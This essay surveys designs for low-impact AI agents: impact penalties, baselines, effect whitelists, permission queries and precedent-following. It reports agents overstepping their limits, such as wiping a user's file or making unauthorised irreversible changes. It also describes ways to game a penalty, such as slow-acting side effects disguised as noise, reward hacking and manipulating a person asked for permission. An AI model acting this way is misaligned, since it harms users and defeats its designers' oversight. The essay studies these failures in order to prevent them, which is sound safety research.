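# Effect whitelisting and impact penalties as designs for low-impact agents

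## Side effects and the idea of a low-impact agent

A low-impact agent does its task and otherwise leaves the world roughly as it would have been. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a language model with access to someone's files. AI safety researchers design low-impact agents because designers almost always specify what a machine should achieve but omit most of what it should leave alone. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but that its task did not call for. Some designs restrict the agent to a list of permitted changes, and others penalize impact of any kind.

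The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody will think of every such side effect in advance.

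### What the reward leaves out

Most work on side effects uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An action is a move the agent can make, and a transition is the change of state that follows, which may be partly random. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula assigns to what just happened. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because each is multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If the next state depends only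 on the present state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

Suppose the robot gets 50 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step, with no discounting. The straight path, which breaks the vase, takes five steps and scores 45 points. The detour around the vase takes seven steps and scores 43. The robot therefore takes the straight path, because it scores two points more.

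In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a test for side effects on a small grid, where the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses points for each step. A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could push it back. A second score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, report that A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms that were advanced for their time, both chose the irreversible push. They found this unsurprising because nothing in the visible reward favoured the other route.

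The reward that a designer would ideally write can be split into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the environment part is much easier to get wrong, because it has to cover everything that could happen beyond the task. They connect this to the frame problem in AI, which is that a description of an action has to settle what stays the same as well as what changes, and the list of what stays the same has no natural end. They also restrict the term "side effect" to harm that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward, so the term excludes accidents during learning.

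*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which an agent damages what its objective omits instead of leaving it alone. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it a little, put the freed resources into one the objective includes, and score higher.

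Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, community well-being) whose squares may sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only the first two, each rises to about 7.1 and the others fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the final state need not be bad in every case. To show that losses can be unlimited, they need further conditions, roughly that omitted attributes can fall far enough and that no gain in one attribute, however large, can make up for the losses it requires elsewhere. The vase fits the pattern because keeping it intact takes the robot time, but the pattern does not cover things that don't compete with the task for any resource.

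Language models still cause harmful side effects, even though they have absorbed a good deal of common sense about vases. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that appends one file to another and does not append the same material again on a second run. An agent met the requirement by emptying the second file, so the task succeeded but the user lost a file that the request gave no permission to touch. Across the frontier agents in the test, 95% of tasks succeeded, but only 37% succeeded without the harm that the testers were checking for. Chen and colleagues chose the 150 tasks from cases where an earlier agent had already done harm, so the figure shows how readily the failure appears under suitable wording and does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

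*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is a better guide to how often this happens. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting, but 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks also included an unauthorised change. These figures include both harmless and harmful changes.

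### Subtracting a penalty for impact

Amodei and colleagues suggested making the agent pay for change in general, so that the designer need not name the vase. In its general form the proposal replaces the task reward with

*total reward = task reward − penalty weight × impact*

The amount subtracted is an impact penalty, and the penalty weight sets how much it counts against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an early version as *U = u − μR*, where *u* is the goal, *R* is the impact and *μ* is the weight. In the arithmetic above, any penalty of more than two points for the breakage makes the detour the better policy. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, provided the measure of impact counts a broken vase as an impact.

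Armstrong and Levinstein observe that, physically, everything an agent does or fails to do alters the whole future, if only by moving particles. It hardly matters if a president's atoms sit slightly to the left of where they would have been, so an impact measure has to pick out the important changes. The way the agent describes the world also matters. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on several impact measures, doubted that a measure could be useful without containing any information about human preferences. She still saw a possible advantage in a separate penalty over simply learning what people value, because people could more easily inspect a reward with an explicit low-impact part.

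The penalty weight is hard to set. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, loosely interpret it as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. If the weight is too low, the agent can do a great deal of damage for a little extra reward. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore cap the task reward and leave the penalty uncapped, so that no success could outweigh an enormous impact. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing. The same trade-off appears with language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do one another favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the cases set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%), and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same margin. *Calibrating Conservatism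 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the same formula but adjusts the weight during operation to bound the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

All of this assumes that the agent ends up with the policy that scores best. Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, later added a warning to an early post on side effects, saying that reward shapes a system's behaviour piece by piece during training and that it is a mistake to treat reward as the goal the system pursues. The warning matters little for a planner that computes its best policy from an explicit formula, but it means that a well-designed penalty doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a trained neural network.

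### Impact compared with what?

To measure impact, the designer needs a baseline, a state of the world to set beside the actual one. Three are in common use.

- **Starting state.** The baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This penalises the agent for everything that has changed since, including the hands of a clock.
- **Inaction baseline.** The baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start. The clock's hands move in that imagined world too, so their movement costs the agent nothing.
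- **Stepwise inaction baseline.** The baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. It moves along with the agent, so each action faces its own comparison.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise version to address a problem they illustrated with a robot whose job is to rescue a vase from the rubbish. The inaction baseline compares the real world with an imagined one in which the robot does nothing and the vase is destroyed. The robot is therefore penalized for as long as the real vase survives, so its best strategy is to collect its reward and then throw the vase away.

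Both inaction baselines depend on what counts as doing nothing. In a simulated grid, the designer adds a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead imagine a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the agent on. Outside the laboratory, either idea can go wrong. A robot that stops dead while carrying a heavy box is not being passive, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. A baseline also doesn't determine how bad a departure from it is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that an agent does harm when its performance falls below the value of a world without it. They then need a second, much lower reference point, because a robot that knocks over a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe.

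### Breaking eggs

An agent that changed nothing would have no side effects, but it would also be useless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this by comparing two tasks, crossing a room that contains a vase and making an omelette. The robot can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Because broken eggs cannot be restored, a strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid the omelette, however much the cook wanted it. With a penalty instead, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small reward gained by taking a short cut does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

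However, the formula only compares the sizes of penalties and rewards; it doesn't test whether a change was necessary. If the robot loses 10 points per step instead of 1, it loses 20 by taking the detour, and a penalty of 5 no longer protects the vase. The distinction between eggs and vase holds only while the designer keeps the penalty's weight in proportion to the rewards.

### Two ways round an endless list

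The alternative, a list of prohibitions, would never be complete. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who adds "don't kill anyone" to an agent's goal, then has to prohibit causing deaths inadvertently, then imprisoning people, then reducing their happiness or liberty. The goal would need more clauses as the agent grew more powerful.

To limit an agent's side effects, Turner proposed in a 2018 post to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else". The allowed effects form an effect whitelist, in which each entry has the form "from this to that". Any change not on the list is either penalized or forbidden. Whoever writes the list has to know what is acceptable but does not have to imagine what could go wrong.

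The other approach is to keep no list of changes and penalise impact using a general measure. Relative reachability penalises the agent when states of the world become harder or impossible to reach, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. People still have to use judgement to choose the baseline, measure and penalty weight, but they don't have to decide on vases or sockets one at a time.

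### A room with five changes

A small room can serve as an example for both approaches. It has five features with two possible values each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 states. The state does not include the robot's position.

| Feature | At the start | After the change | Can the robot undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | whole | broken | no |
| Disk | holds data | wiped | no |
| Tile | red | blue | yes |
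| Door | closed | open | yes |
| Lamp | broken | mended | yes |

The tile example comes from Turner's post. The designers want the robot to find a short route over blue tiles and reward it for doing so, but the robot carries a can of blue spray paint. Painting a red tile blue satisfies the reward but defeats its purpose. The open door does neither good nor harm. The mended lamp is also a side effect, since the task did not call for it, but it is a welcome one. Amodei and colleagues remark that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided.

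Each state can be written as five digits in the order of the table, with 0 for a feature that is the same as at the start and 1 for a feature that differs. The room begins at 00000. Each action other than doing nothing flips one digit, and the first two digits can go from 0 to 1 but never back. Inaction changes nothing, so while the robot is alone, the starting state and the inaction baseline are both 00000 at every step. The stepwise baseline can differ because it includes the effects of the robot's earlier actions. If the robot breaks the vase and then opens the door, the room is at 10010, and the stepwise baseline for the second action is 10000 because the vase was already broken.

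## The case for effect whitelisting

An effect whitelist for this room could have a single entry, "closed door to open door". To follow even this short list, the robot has to detect when one kind of object has become another, although its camera data will sometimes be misleading. Alexander Turner proposed a way to do this in *Worrying about the Vase*, a June 2018 post.

### From objects to a penalty

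The procedure has four steps.

1. The agent divides what it observes into separate objects.
2. For each object, it keeps a probability distribution over the categories to which the object might belong. It might give an object a probability of 0.5 of being a chair, 0.3 of being a phone and 0.2 of being a computer.
3. People show the agent examples of acceptable behaviour, such as videos. Whenever an object in these demonstrations passes from one category to another, that change goes on the whitelist.
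4. After each action, the agent compares its new beliefs about each object with its previous ones. If probability has moved from one category to another along an unlisted change, the agent pays a penalty in proportion to the amount that moved.

In *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, Rohin Shah (2018) gives the example of a whitelist that might permit an agent to turn a carrot into carrot slices, while an agent that turns a vase into a broken vase loses reward.

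Suppose the robot assigns an object a probability of 0.9 of being a vase and 0.1 of being a heap of shards. If it knocks the object over, the two probabilities swap. This moves a probability of 0.8 from "vase" to "shards", so the penalty is 0.8 times the penalty weight. In the box-moving task, the shortcut through the vase saved two points, so the detour scores higher with any weight above 2.5.

With more than two categories, only part of a shift in probability may be penalized. Suppose the whitelist contains "carrot to slices" but not "carrot to pulp". Before cutting, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to "carrot", 0.05 to "slices" and 0.05 to "pulp". Afterwards, it assigns 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. "Carrot" has lost 0.8, of which 0.65 went to "slices" and 0.15 to "pulp". The robot is penalized for the 0.15, even if it cut the carrot well and just couldn't see the result clearly.

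Turner's follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), notes that vector arithmetic, minimum and maximum are enough to compute a penalty of this kind. One formula that fits the description is

*probability moved from a to b = min(fall in the probability of a, rise in the probability of b)*

The agent sums this over all unlisted pairs. The formula is exact when only one category loses probability or only one gains it. If several lose and several gain, the designer can't tell from the figures how much probability moved between each pair, and adding the minimums can count the same probability twice. The designer then needs another rule, such as dividing each loss among the gaining categories in proportion to their gains.

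The penalty depends only on what the agent believed before and after a step, so a designer can subtract it from the reward at each step without changing the learning algorithm. The basic version also doesn't require the agent to have a complete model of its surroundings. Turner mentions a variant with a quota, in which an unlisted change is penalized only after it has happened more often than it would have if the agent had not acted. If customers would have broken two cups in a shop anyway, only a third breakage is penalized. That variant does need a reasonably accurate model to estimate what would have happened. It also leaves the agent with a reason to restrain the customers, a tendency that Turner named clinginess.

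In the comments on Turner's post, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised two doubts about the comparison of beliefs. He first suggested that an agent already certain of its plan might register no change when it carried the plan out, since it had expected the breakage. Turner replied that the agent compares what it believes an object to be now with what it believes the object to be one step later, so it is penalized even for breakage it foresaw. Demski also objected that a penalty on shifting beliefs discourages learning, a problem the proposal does not itself solve. Suppose the robot thinks in dim light that an object is equally likely to be a vase or a jug, then switches on a lamp and becomes 95% sure that it is a jug. Its probability for "jug" has risen by 0.45, although the object has not changed. Turner had noticed this too, but regarded it as part of the wider problem of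 getting agents to want to learn about the world.

### Changes instead of states

The list stays short because its entries concern changes in objects. The five-change room has 32 states, so a designer deciding which moves between whole states to allow would have to sort through 992 ordered pairs of different states. The room has only ten object changes, because each of its five features can change in two directions.

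A whitelist entry permits only the change it names, so "carrot to slices" does not allow the robot to burn the carrot. When a commenter suggested sorting objects by how freely the agent may handle them, Turner answered that this would require the agent to learn what every object is for. The whitelist is meant to allow only safe outcomes, and Turner accepts that it will exclude some good ones.

Because a whitelist works at the level of objects, it can also allow large effects that everybody wants. Turner borrows an example from Taylor and colleagues, in which an agent has to build a house for a homeless family. The agent should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but it would be perverse to stop it from greatly improving the family's circumstances. A general penalty on large effects would penalise both. A whitelist penalises "house to rubble" because nobody has listed it, but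 does not penalise the family's new prospects because they do not appear as a change in any object's category.

### Direction and chaining

The list is directed, so permitting a change does not permit its reverse. If a designer lists "shards to vase", the robot may mend a vase but will still incur a penalty for breaking one. A measure such as the total distance that particles have moved cannot distinguish the two, because the particles travel equally far either way. One commenter on the post called directedness a very important property because it can separate causing an irreversible event from preventing one.

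The designer has to specify the asymmetry, however. Until the designer whitelists mending, the robot receives the same penalty for repairing a vase as for breaking it. Because whitelist entries are directed, a robot that may open doors but has no entry for closing them receives no penalty for opening a door and a penalty of 0.8 for closing it. If it paints a red tile blue and then paints it red again, the repainting adds another 0.8. The penalty in its simple form therefore discourages the agent from correcting its own mistakes.

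Turner also wrote that the whitelist is "provably closed under transitivity", meaning that if it permits a change from *a* to *b* and one from *b* to *c*, it also permits a change from *a* to *c*. Shah objected in the comments that this holds only if the agent can make both changes and how hard they are does not matter. Going through *b* may be much harder than going straight from *a* to *c*. Suppose the list contains "carrot to slices" and "slices to soup". A cook with a knife and a pot can make soup without penalty, but a robot with only a powerful blender, which turns a whole carrot into soup in one step, receives a penalty of 0.8 for the same result.

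Shah proposed adding the missing entries. A whitelist is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and a computer can easily find every pair of points connected by a chain of arrows. Turner agreed that the missing direct entry could make the agent use more time or resources, and explained that the original claim was about preferences, meaning that someone who accepts changes from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* should not object when *a* becomes *c* over time.

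Shah was right about the mechanism, and Turner's principle about preferences is doubtful. People often accept each step in a chain of changes for a reason that does not apply to the whole chain. A gardener's demonstrations might include cutting a few flowers for the table ("growing flower to cut flower") and throwing out last week's bouquet ("cut flower to compost"). Nobody who watched them would conclude that the robot may turn the flower bed into compost. Leaving "growing flower to compost" off the list does not prevent this, because the robot can take the two listed steps in succession without penalty. Anyone checking the list must therefore also check the chains it allows, and the number of chains grows quickly. Five entries that link six categories in a row permit fifteen changes.

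### Positions instead of categories

Categories are coarse, and Turner treats them as a rough approximation to the real question of which objects may change and in what ways. A neural network typically represents an object as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, a latent space. In a well-constructed latent space, similar objects should lie close together. The agent can then record each demonstrated change as a pair of points, where the object started and where it ended. When it later observes an object move from *z₁* to *z₂*, it computes

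*dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min over listed changes of [d(z₁, start) + d(z₂, end)]*

Here *d* is straight-line distance. For each listed change, the agent adds the distance between the new and listed starting points to the distance between the new and listed end points. The penalty is the smallest of these sums. In the following example, the latent space has two dimensions and the list contains only the change from (0,0) to (1,0).

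| Observed change | Distance between starts | Distance between ends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,0.1) to (1,0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0,0) to (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The listed change has no penalty and its reverse has a penalty of 2, so the penalty in this version also depends on the direction of the change. The same movement in a somewhat different object also has a penalty of 2 (third row), while in a very similar object it gets most of the reduction given to the listed change (fourth row). Turner hoped that listing one example of painting a tile would in this way reduce the penalty for other paint jobs without removing it. How far this reduction should extend is a separate problem.

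In the last row nothing has moved, but the formula still gives a penalty of 1. It can therefore apply only to changes that the agent has observed, which is how Turner words it. Even then, a drift from (0,0) to (0.01,0) counts as a change and gets a penalty of 0.99, and a real network's reading of an untouched object will drift a little from one moment to the next. Turner compares listed changes to one-way wormholes, which suggests a repair, since a traveller can use a wormhole but can also walk. If the penalty were the smaller of the dissimilarity and the direct distance from *z₁* to *z₂*, it would be 0 for standing still, 0.01 for the small drift, and still 1 for the reversal.

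Chaining is harder in a latent space than with categories, where a chain either connects or it doesn't, as Turner conceded to Shah. One listed change may end at (1,0) and another begin at (1.1,0), so somebody has to decide whether the gap is small enough to count as a link.

### Scores for the five-change room

Suppose the whitelist for the room with five changes contains only "closed door to open door". Suppose also that each visible change lowers the probability the robot assigns to the original category from 0.9 to 0.1, and that the robot uses everyday categories, including disks, vases, red tiles and blue tiles.

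| Change | Probability moved along an unlisted change | Is the change welcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Vase broken | 0.8 | no |
| Disk wiped | 0 | no |
| Tile painted blue | 0.8 | no |
| Door opened | 0 | indifferent |
| Lamp mended | 0.8 | yes |

The whitelist handles the vase and the tile well, although nobody mentioned either. Turner used the tile to show how a whitelist can block some kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Because "red tile to blue tile" is not on the list, the robot has a reason to look for a path that is already blue.

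The whitelist penalizes mending the lamp as much as breaking the vase. Adding the entry "broken lamp to working lamp" would fix this.

The wiped disk is a more serious failure. It is still a disk, so the robot's belief about what kind of object it is does not change and the penalty is zero. Turner gives nearly the same case, a robot that passes powerful magnets over a hard drive, and describes whitelisting as "wholly unable to capture" the importance of the information an object holds. Turner did not see how to represent that importance sensibly even in a latent space. A designer could split the category into "disk with data" and "empty disk", and the wiped disk would then score 0.8 like the vase, if the robot could tell the two apart. But the designer would have to think of wiped disks when choosing the categories, and whitelisting was meant to spare designers from imagining everything that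 might go wrong.

A commenter on the post pointed out a similar problem with location, since people sometimes drop things where nobody can retrieve them. A vase at the bottom of a well is still a vase, so it would also score zero. Turner had not considered this case, and suggested that the task reward would have to cover some of it.

### The grid-world experiment

Turner tested the category version on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each no larger than five squares by five and containing breakable objects and a goal square. Two agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. Both earned reward for reaching the goal as quickly as possible, with no explicit penalty for breaking things, but one also received the whitelist penalty.

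To simulate an imperfect camera, the program drew the probability that the agent assigned to an object's true category from a bell curve centred on 0.8 and cut off at 0 and 1. The curve's standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At the highest setting, two looks at an untouched vase could easily give 0.9 and then 0.7, a drop that resembles a small breakage.

Over the 100 worlds, the ordinary learner broke more than 80 objects. The agent with the whitelist broke almost none, and at moderate noise it completed every world without side effects. It became less reliable at the task as noise increased, failing up to 10 of the 100 worlds at the highest level, whereas the ordinary learner failed none. Its errors were therefore mostly due to excessive caution, as one would expect if misread objects made safe routes appear to incur penalties.

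The result shows that the penalty works under noise when the agent already has the right objects and categories. The program supplied these, so the experiment could not show whether a real vision system would divide a kitchen into suitable objects, or whether demonstrations would produce a good whitelist for a kitchen. We can learn little from the ordinary learner's 80 breakages alone, since its reward gave it no reason to avoid objects.

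Turner also describes a loophole in the correction for noise. The more likely a shift in belief is to have come from noise, the less the program penalizes it. An agent could exploit this by causing its side effects slowly. If a vase crumbles over 40 steps and each step shifts 0.02 of probability, every shift looks like noise and the agent incurs almost no penalty. Without the correction, the 40 small penalties would add up to 0.8. Turner expected the problem to disappear for an advanced agent whose beliefs were accurate enough to need no correction.

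### What a gap in the list costs

The strongest claim in Turner's post is that "an incomplete whitelist means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". If a designer forgets an entry in a list of prohibitions, the agent can make a harmful change without penalty, whereas a missing entry in a whitelist only penalises a harmless change. Shah agreed that this makes the approach "safe by default" and compared it with computer security, where a similar principle favours listing what is allowed over what is banned.

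The vase and the tile illustrate this advantage, but the claim holds only under three conditions. The first is that the penalty for a change must outweigh whatever the agent gains from it. Turner saw this trade-off as a strength, because an agent under an absolute ban can be left with no permitted action when no perfect outcome is available. But it also means that the agent may still cause an unforeseen effect, even though that effect is penalized.

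The listed changes must also be harmless wherever the agent makes them. Victoria Krakovna, commenting on Turner's follow-up post, imagined an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which breaks it a few steps later. If the agent is penalised only for what its latest action changes, and the list permits "vase near belt to vase on belt", it receives no penalty for the breakage. Yet in a vase factory, putting a vase on the belt is part of the job. Krakovna concluded that the list would have to reflect accurate knowledge of causes in each task, which she thought was a lot to ask. Turner replied that the follow-up's version simulates the future with and without the action and penalises each later effect once. That answers the objection in principle, but it requires an agent that can predict everything its actions set in motion, which Turner agreed was demanding.

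Finally, the agent must see the world in suitable terms. Turner lists the assumptions openly and does not assert that they hold:

- The agent's model of the world, or its observations, can be split into discrete objects. The agent need not identify a forest, a tree in it and the tree's bark all at once, and it need not represent things like the sky as objects at all.
- The agent's ontology, meaning the categories into which it divides the world, describes the great majority of harmful side effects at least indirectly. Pollution might escape the penalty at first, for example, but it would go on to cause many changes that do not.
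- The ontology stays the same. An agent that came to see a floor as a collection of separate tiles might no longer count removing them as damage.

The latent-space version makes the second assumption slightly weaker, requiring that the learned space capture most of the relevant side effects. Shah was reluctant to assume that anyone could identify one part of an AI system as its ontology. In 2018 the obvious candidate was the output of an object detector. Turner notes that an agent using such a detector must distinguish an object that has left its field of view from one that has ceased to exist. Otherwise, it could tip a vase off a shelf, look away while the vase falls, and then look back at what it takes to be a new object that has always been a heap of shards.

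Even when all of this holds, "missed opportunities" can understate the harm. A robot whose list lacks "burning curtain to wet curtain" has a reason not to put out a fire. Turner also worried that whitelisting could leave people stuck in a tolerable future that is worse than it need be, and so wanted the list to stay open to additions after training. If one unlisted change blocked many otherwise rewarding plans, the agent could ask a person whether to add it. Turner stipulated that the agent should be indifferent to the answer, because an agent that gains from a yes has a motive to manipulate the person it asks.

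## The case for strict permissions: asking the user and following precedent

If a whitelist only penalizes unlisted changes, an agent will still break the vase when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. A stricter rule forbids every unlisted change until a person permits it, whatever the reward. Most of the work on strict rules is about how the agent can get that permission without asking about everything.

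### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a set of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent knows that some features are free, meaning it may change them, and that others are locked, meaning it must not. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user permits a change. Someone who asks a robot to turn off a switch implies that the switch and the robot's own position are free, but not that the robot may dirty the carpet on the way.

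The agent finds its policy with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints. The program solves for visit counts, which are how often the agent expects to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. It picks the counts that give the highest total reward while meeting two constraints. First, the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Second, the count must be zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The program has no penalty weight, so no reward can outweigh this ban. If no counts meet both constraints, the agent has no permitted way of doing the task.

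In the room with five changes, a robot that may change only the door can use 2 of the 32 states, 00000 and 00010. Each further permission doubles that number. The robot may also close the door again, because a free feature can change in both directions. The ban protects even the disk, which the whitelist missed, if the designer has made the disk's contents a feature. But it also covers temporary changes, so the robot may not open a locked door and shut it behind itself. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest another kind of feature, which the agent may change if it restores the original value by the end of the task.

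### Choosing what to ask

In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The alternatives lead through a room of boxes and then a closed inner door. In that room, the robot can push the first box out of its way, push the second box, or go around all the boxes, in that order of preference. It knows the layout perfectly, but not whether the user minds about the carpet, the boxes or the doors.

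To avoid needless questions, the robot first works out which answers could change its plan. It plans as if every unknown feature were free and finds the carpet route. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which gives the route that moves the first box and opens the inner door. It repeats this with different combinations of the features its plans have changed so far, until no new features appear. The process finds the carpet, two boxes and the inner door. None of these plans changes a third box or an outside door, so the robot need not ask about them.

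Four features can be locked in 16 combinations, but here the robot has to compute only five plans. An earlier plan remains the best if the additional locks are on features it does not change, and if one combination leaves no route, further locks cannot create one. In the worst case, though, the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature.

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about two features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. A question's regret is the score the robot would have reached with the best alternative question, minus the score it reaches with this one. Regret depends on what the user turns out to permit, so the robot finds the highest possible regret for each question and picks the question for which it is lowest.

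Suppose the carpet route is worth 10 points, the route past the first box 8, the route past the second box 7 and the walk round the boxes 5. The robot can also take a long detour that changes nothing and is worth 0.

| The robot asks about | Worst case: the user permits only | Score with the best other question | Score with this question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and inner door | first box and inner door | 8 | 5 | 3 |
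| carpet and first box | first box and inner door | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| first box and inner door | carpet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The other three pairs have a worst regret of 8 or 10, so the robot asks about the carpet and the inner door. Permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door behind it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method over 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each an unknown feature. The robot lost no points for walking on carpet and up to one point for each other square, so it could usually gain from permission. A carpet-free path along the edge always gave it a safe route. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case, and the exhaustive search became so slow that they report its computing time only for questions about one, two or three features. A less computationally demanding greedy method often did as well on short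 questions but fell behind on longer ones. When they compared questions about two and four features, the gap was largest for four-feature questions when all ten carpets were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, even random questions did well.

This test measured the quality of the robot's questions, which does not affect safety. The robot computes its final route under the ban whatever it asks, so a poor question can leave it with a slow route but not a forbidden one.

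The robot in these trials always had a safe route to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Standing still would be trivially safe, so they also require the robot to reach its goal. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free, then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

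In one example, a robot can reach a switch by two routes. Both change feature A, while one also changes B and the other also changes C. The user permits changing A with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be permitted asks about B or C first and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with A, it needs 1.7 on average, because half the time the user forbids changing A, which rules out both routes.

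More generally, the robot can prove that no safe route exists by finding a locked feature on every route. It can prove that one exists by finding a free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all routes if all were locked (here, A alone, or B with C). Zhang and colleagues devised two rules of thumb that weigh progress on both proofs. On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the optimal sequence. They also took much less time to compute than the optimal sequence, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

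### A guarantee or a price

Turner compared the 2018 method with the soft whitelist and liked the 2018 method's guarantee, but still preferred the flexibility of a penalty, because an agent under a ban will do anything to prevent an unlisted effect. However, a designer who uses a ban does not have to choose a penalty weight, which is difficult.

A ban might often do little to stop current software agents from completing their tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that almost all of the unsafe actions it identified were unnecessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Overwritten files and deleted data were the most common. In 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk, so telling agents to ask whenever they saw a risk would probably not have helped much. A fixed list of permissions does not depend on agents noticing risks. However, these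 figures cover only actions already known to be unsafe, and a ban would also block harmless ones.

A ban also takes more preparation. Turner's method needs a system that can pick out objects and say what they probably are, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent needs a designer to list every feature and its possible values. Turner doubted that this would work outside toy grids. A door can be shut but unlocked, or slightly ajar, and someone must decide where "open" begins. Turner also found it odd to assume that people can list all the features but don't have time to mark each one as free or locked, since marking would take only about as long as listing. But different people could do the two jobs. A manufacturer could list the features of a typical house once, while every household would have to mark them for itself.

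The linear program also requires a complete model of what each action does, which the basic whitelist penalty does not. Turner was unsure whether the ban could handle random outcomes. The robot may not take any route with even a tiny probability of ending in a forbidden state, so a robot that sometimes slips could not pass near the vase. The 2020 paper mentions capping the expected time in forbidden states instead of setting it to zero, but the guarantee would then only limit risk. Even when outcomes are certain, the guarantee covers only the features that the designer has listed.

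### Following precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not use a list of features. It follows precedent instead, which means it should not cause anything that has never happened before. The agent has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf.

1. It updates the probabilities of a large collection of world-models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions.
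2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of the total probability, for example 95%.
3. It judges each policy by the expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that policy, and prefers the policy with the best worst case.
4. It estimates what the mentor would earn, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their probabilities. If the mentor would do better by a large enough margin, which is partly random, or if the agent's own worst case is worth zero, the mentor chooses the action.

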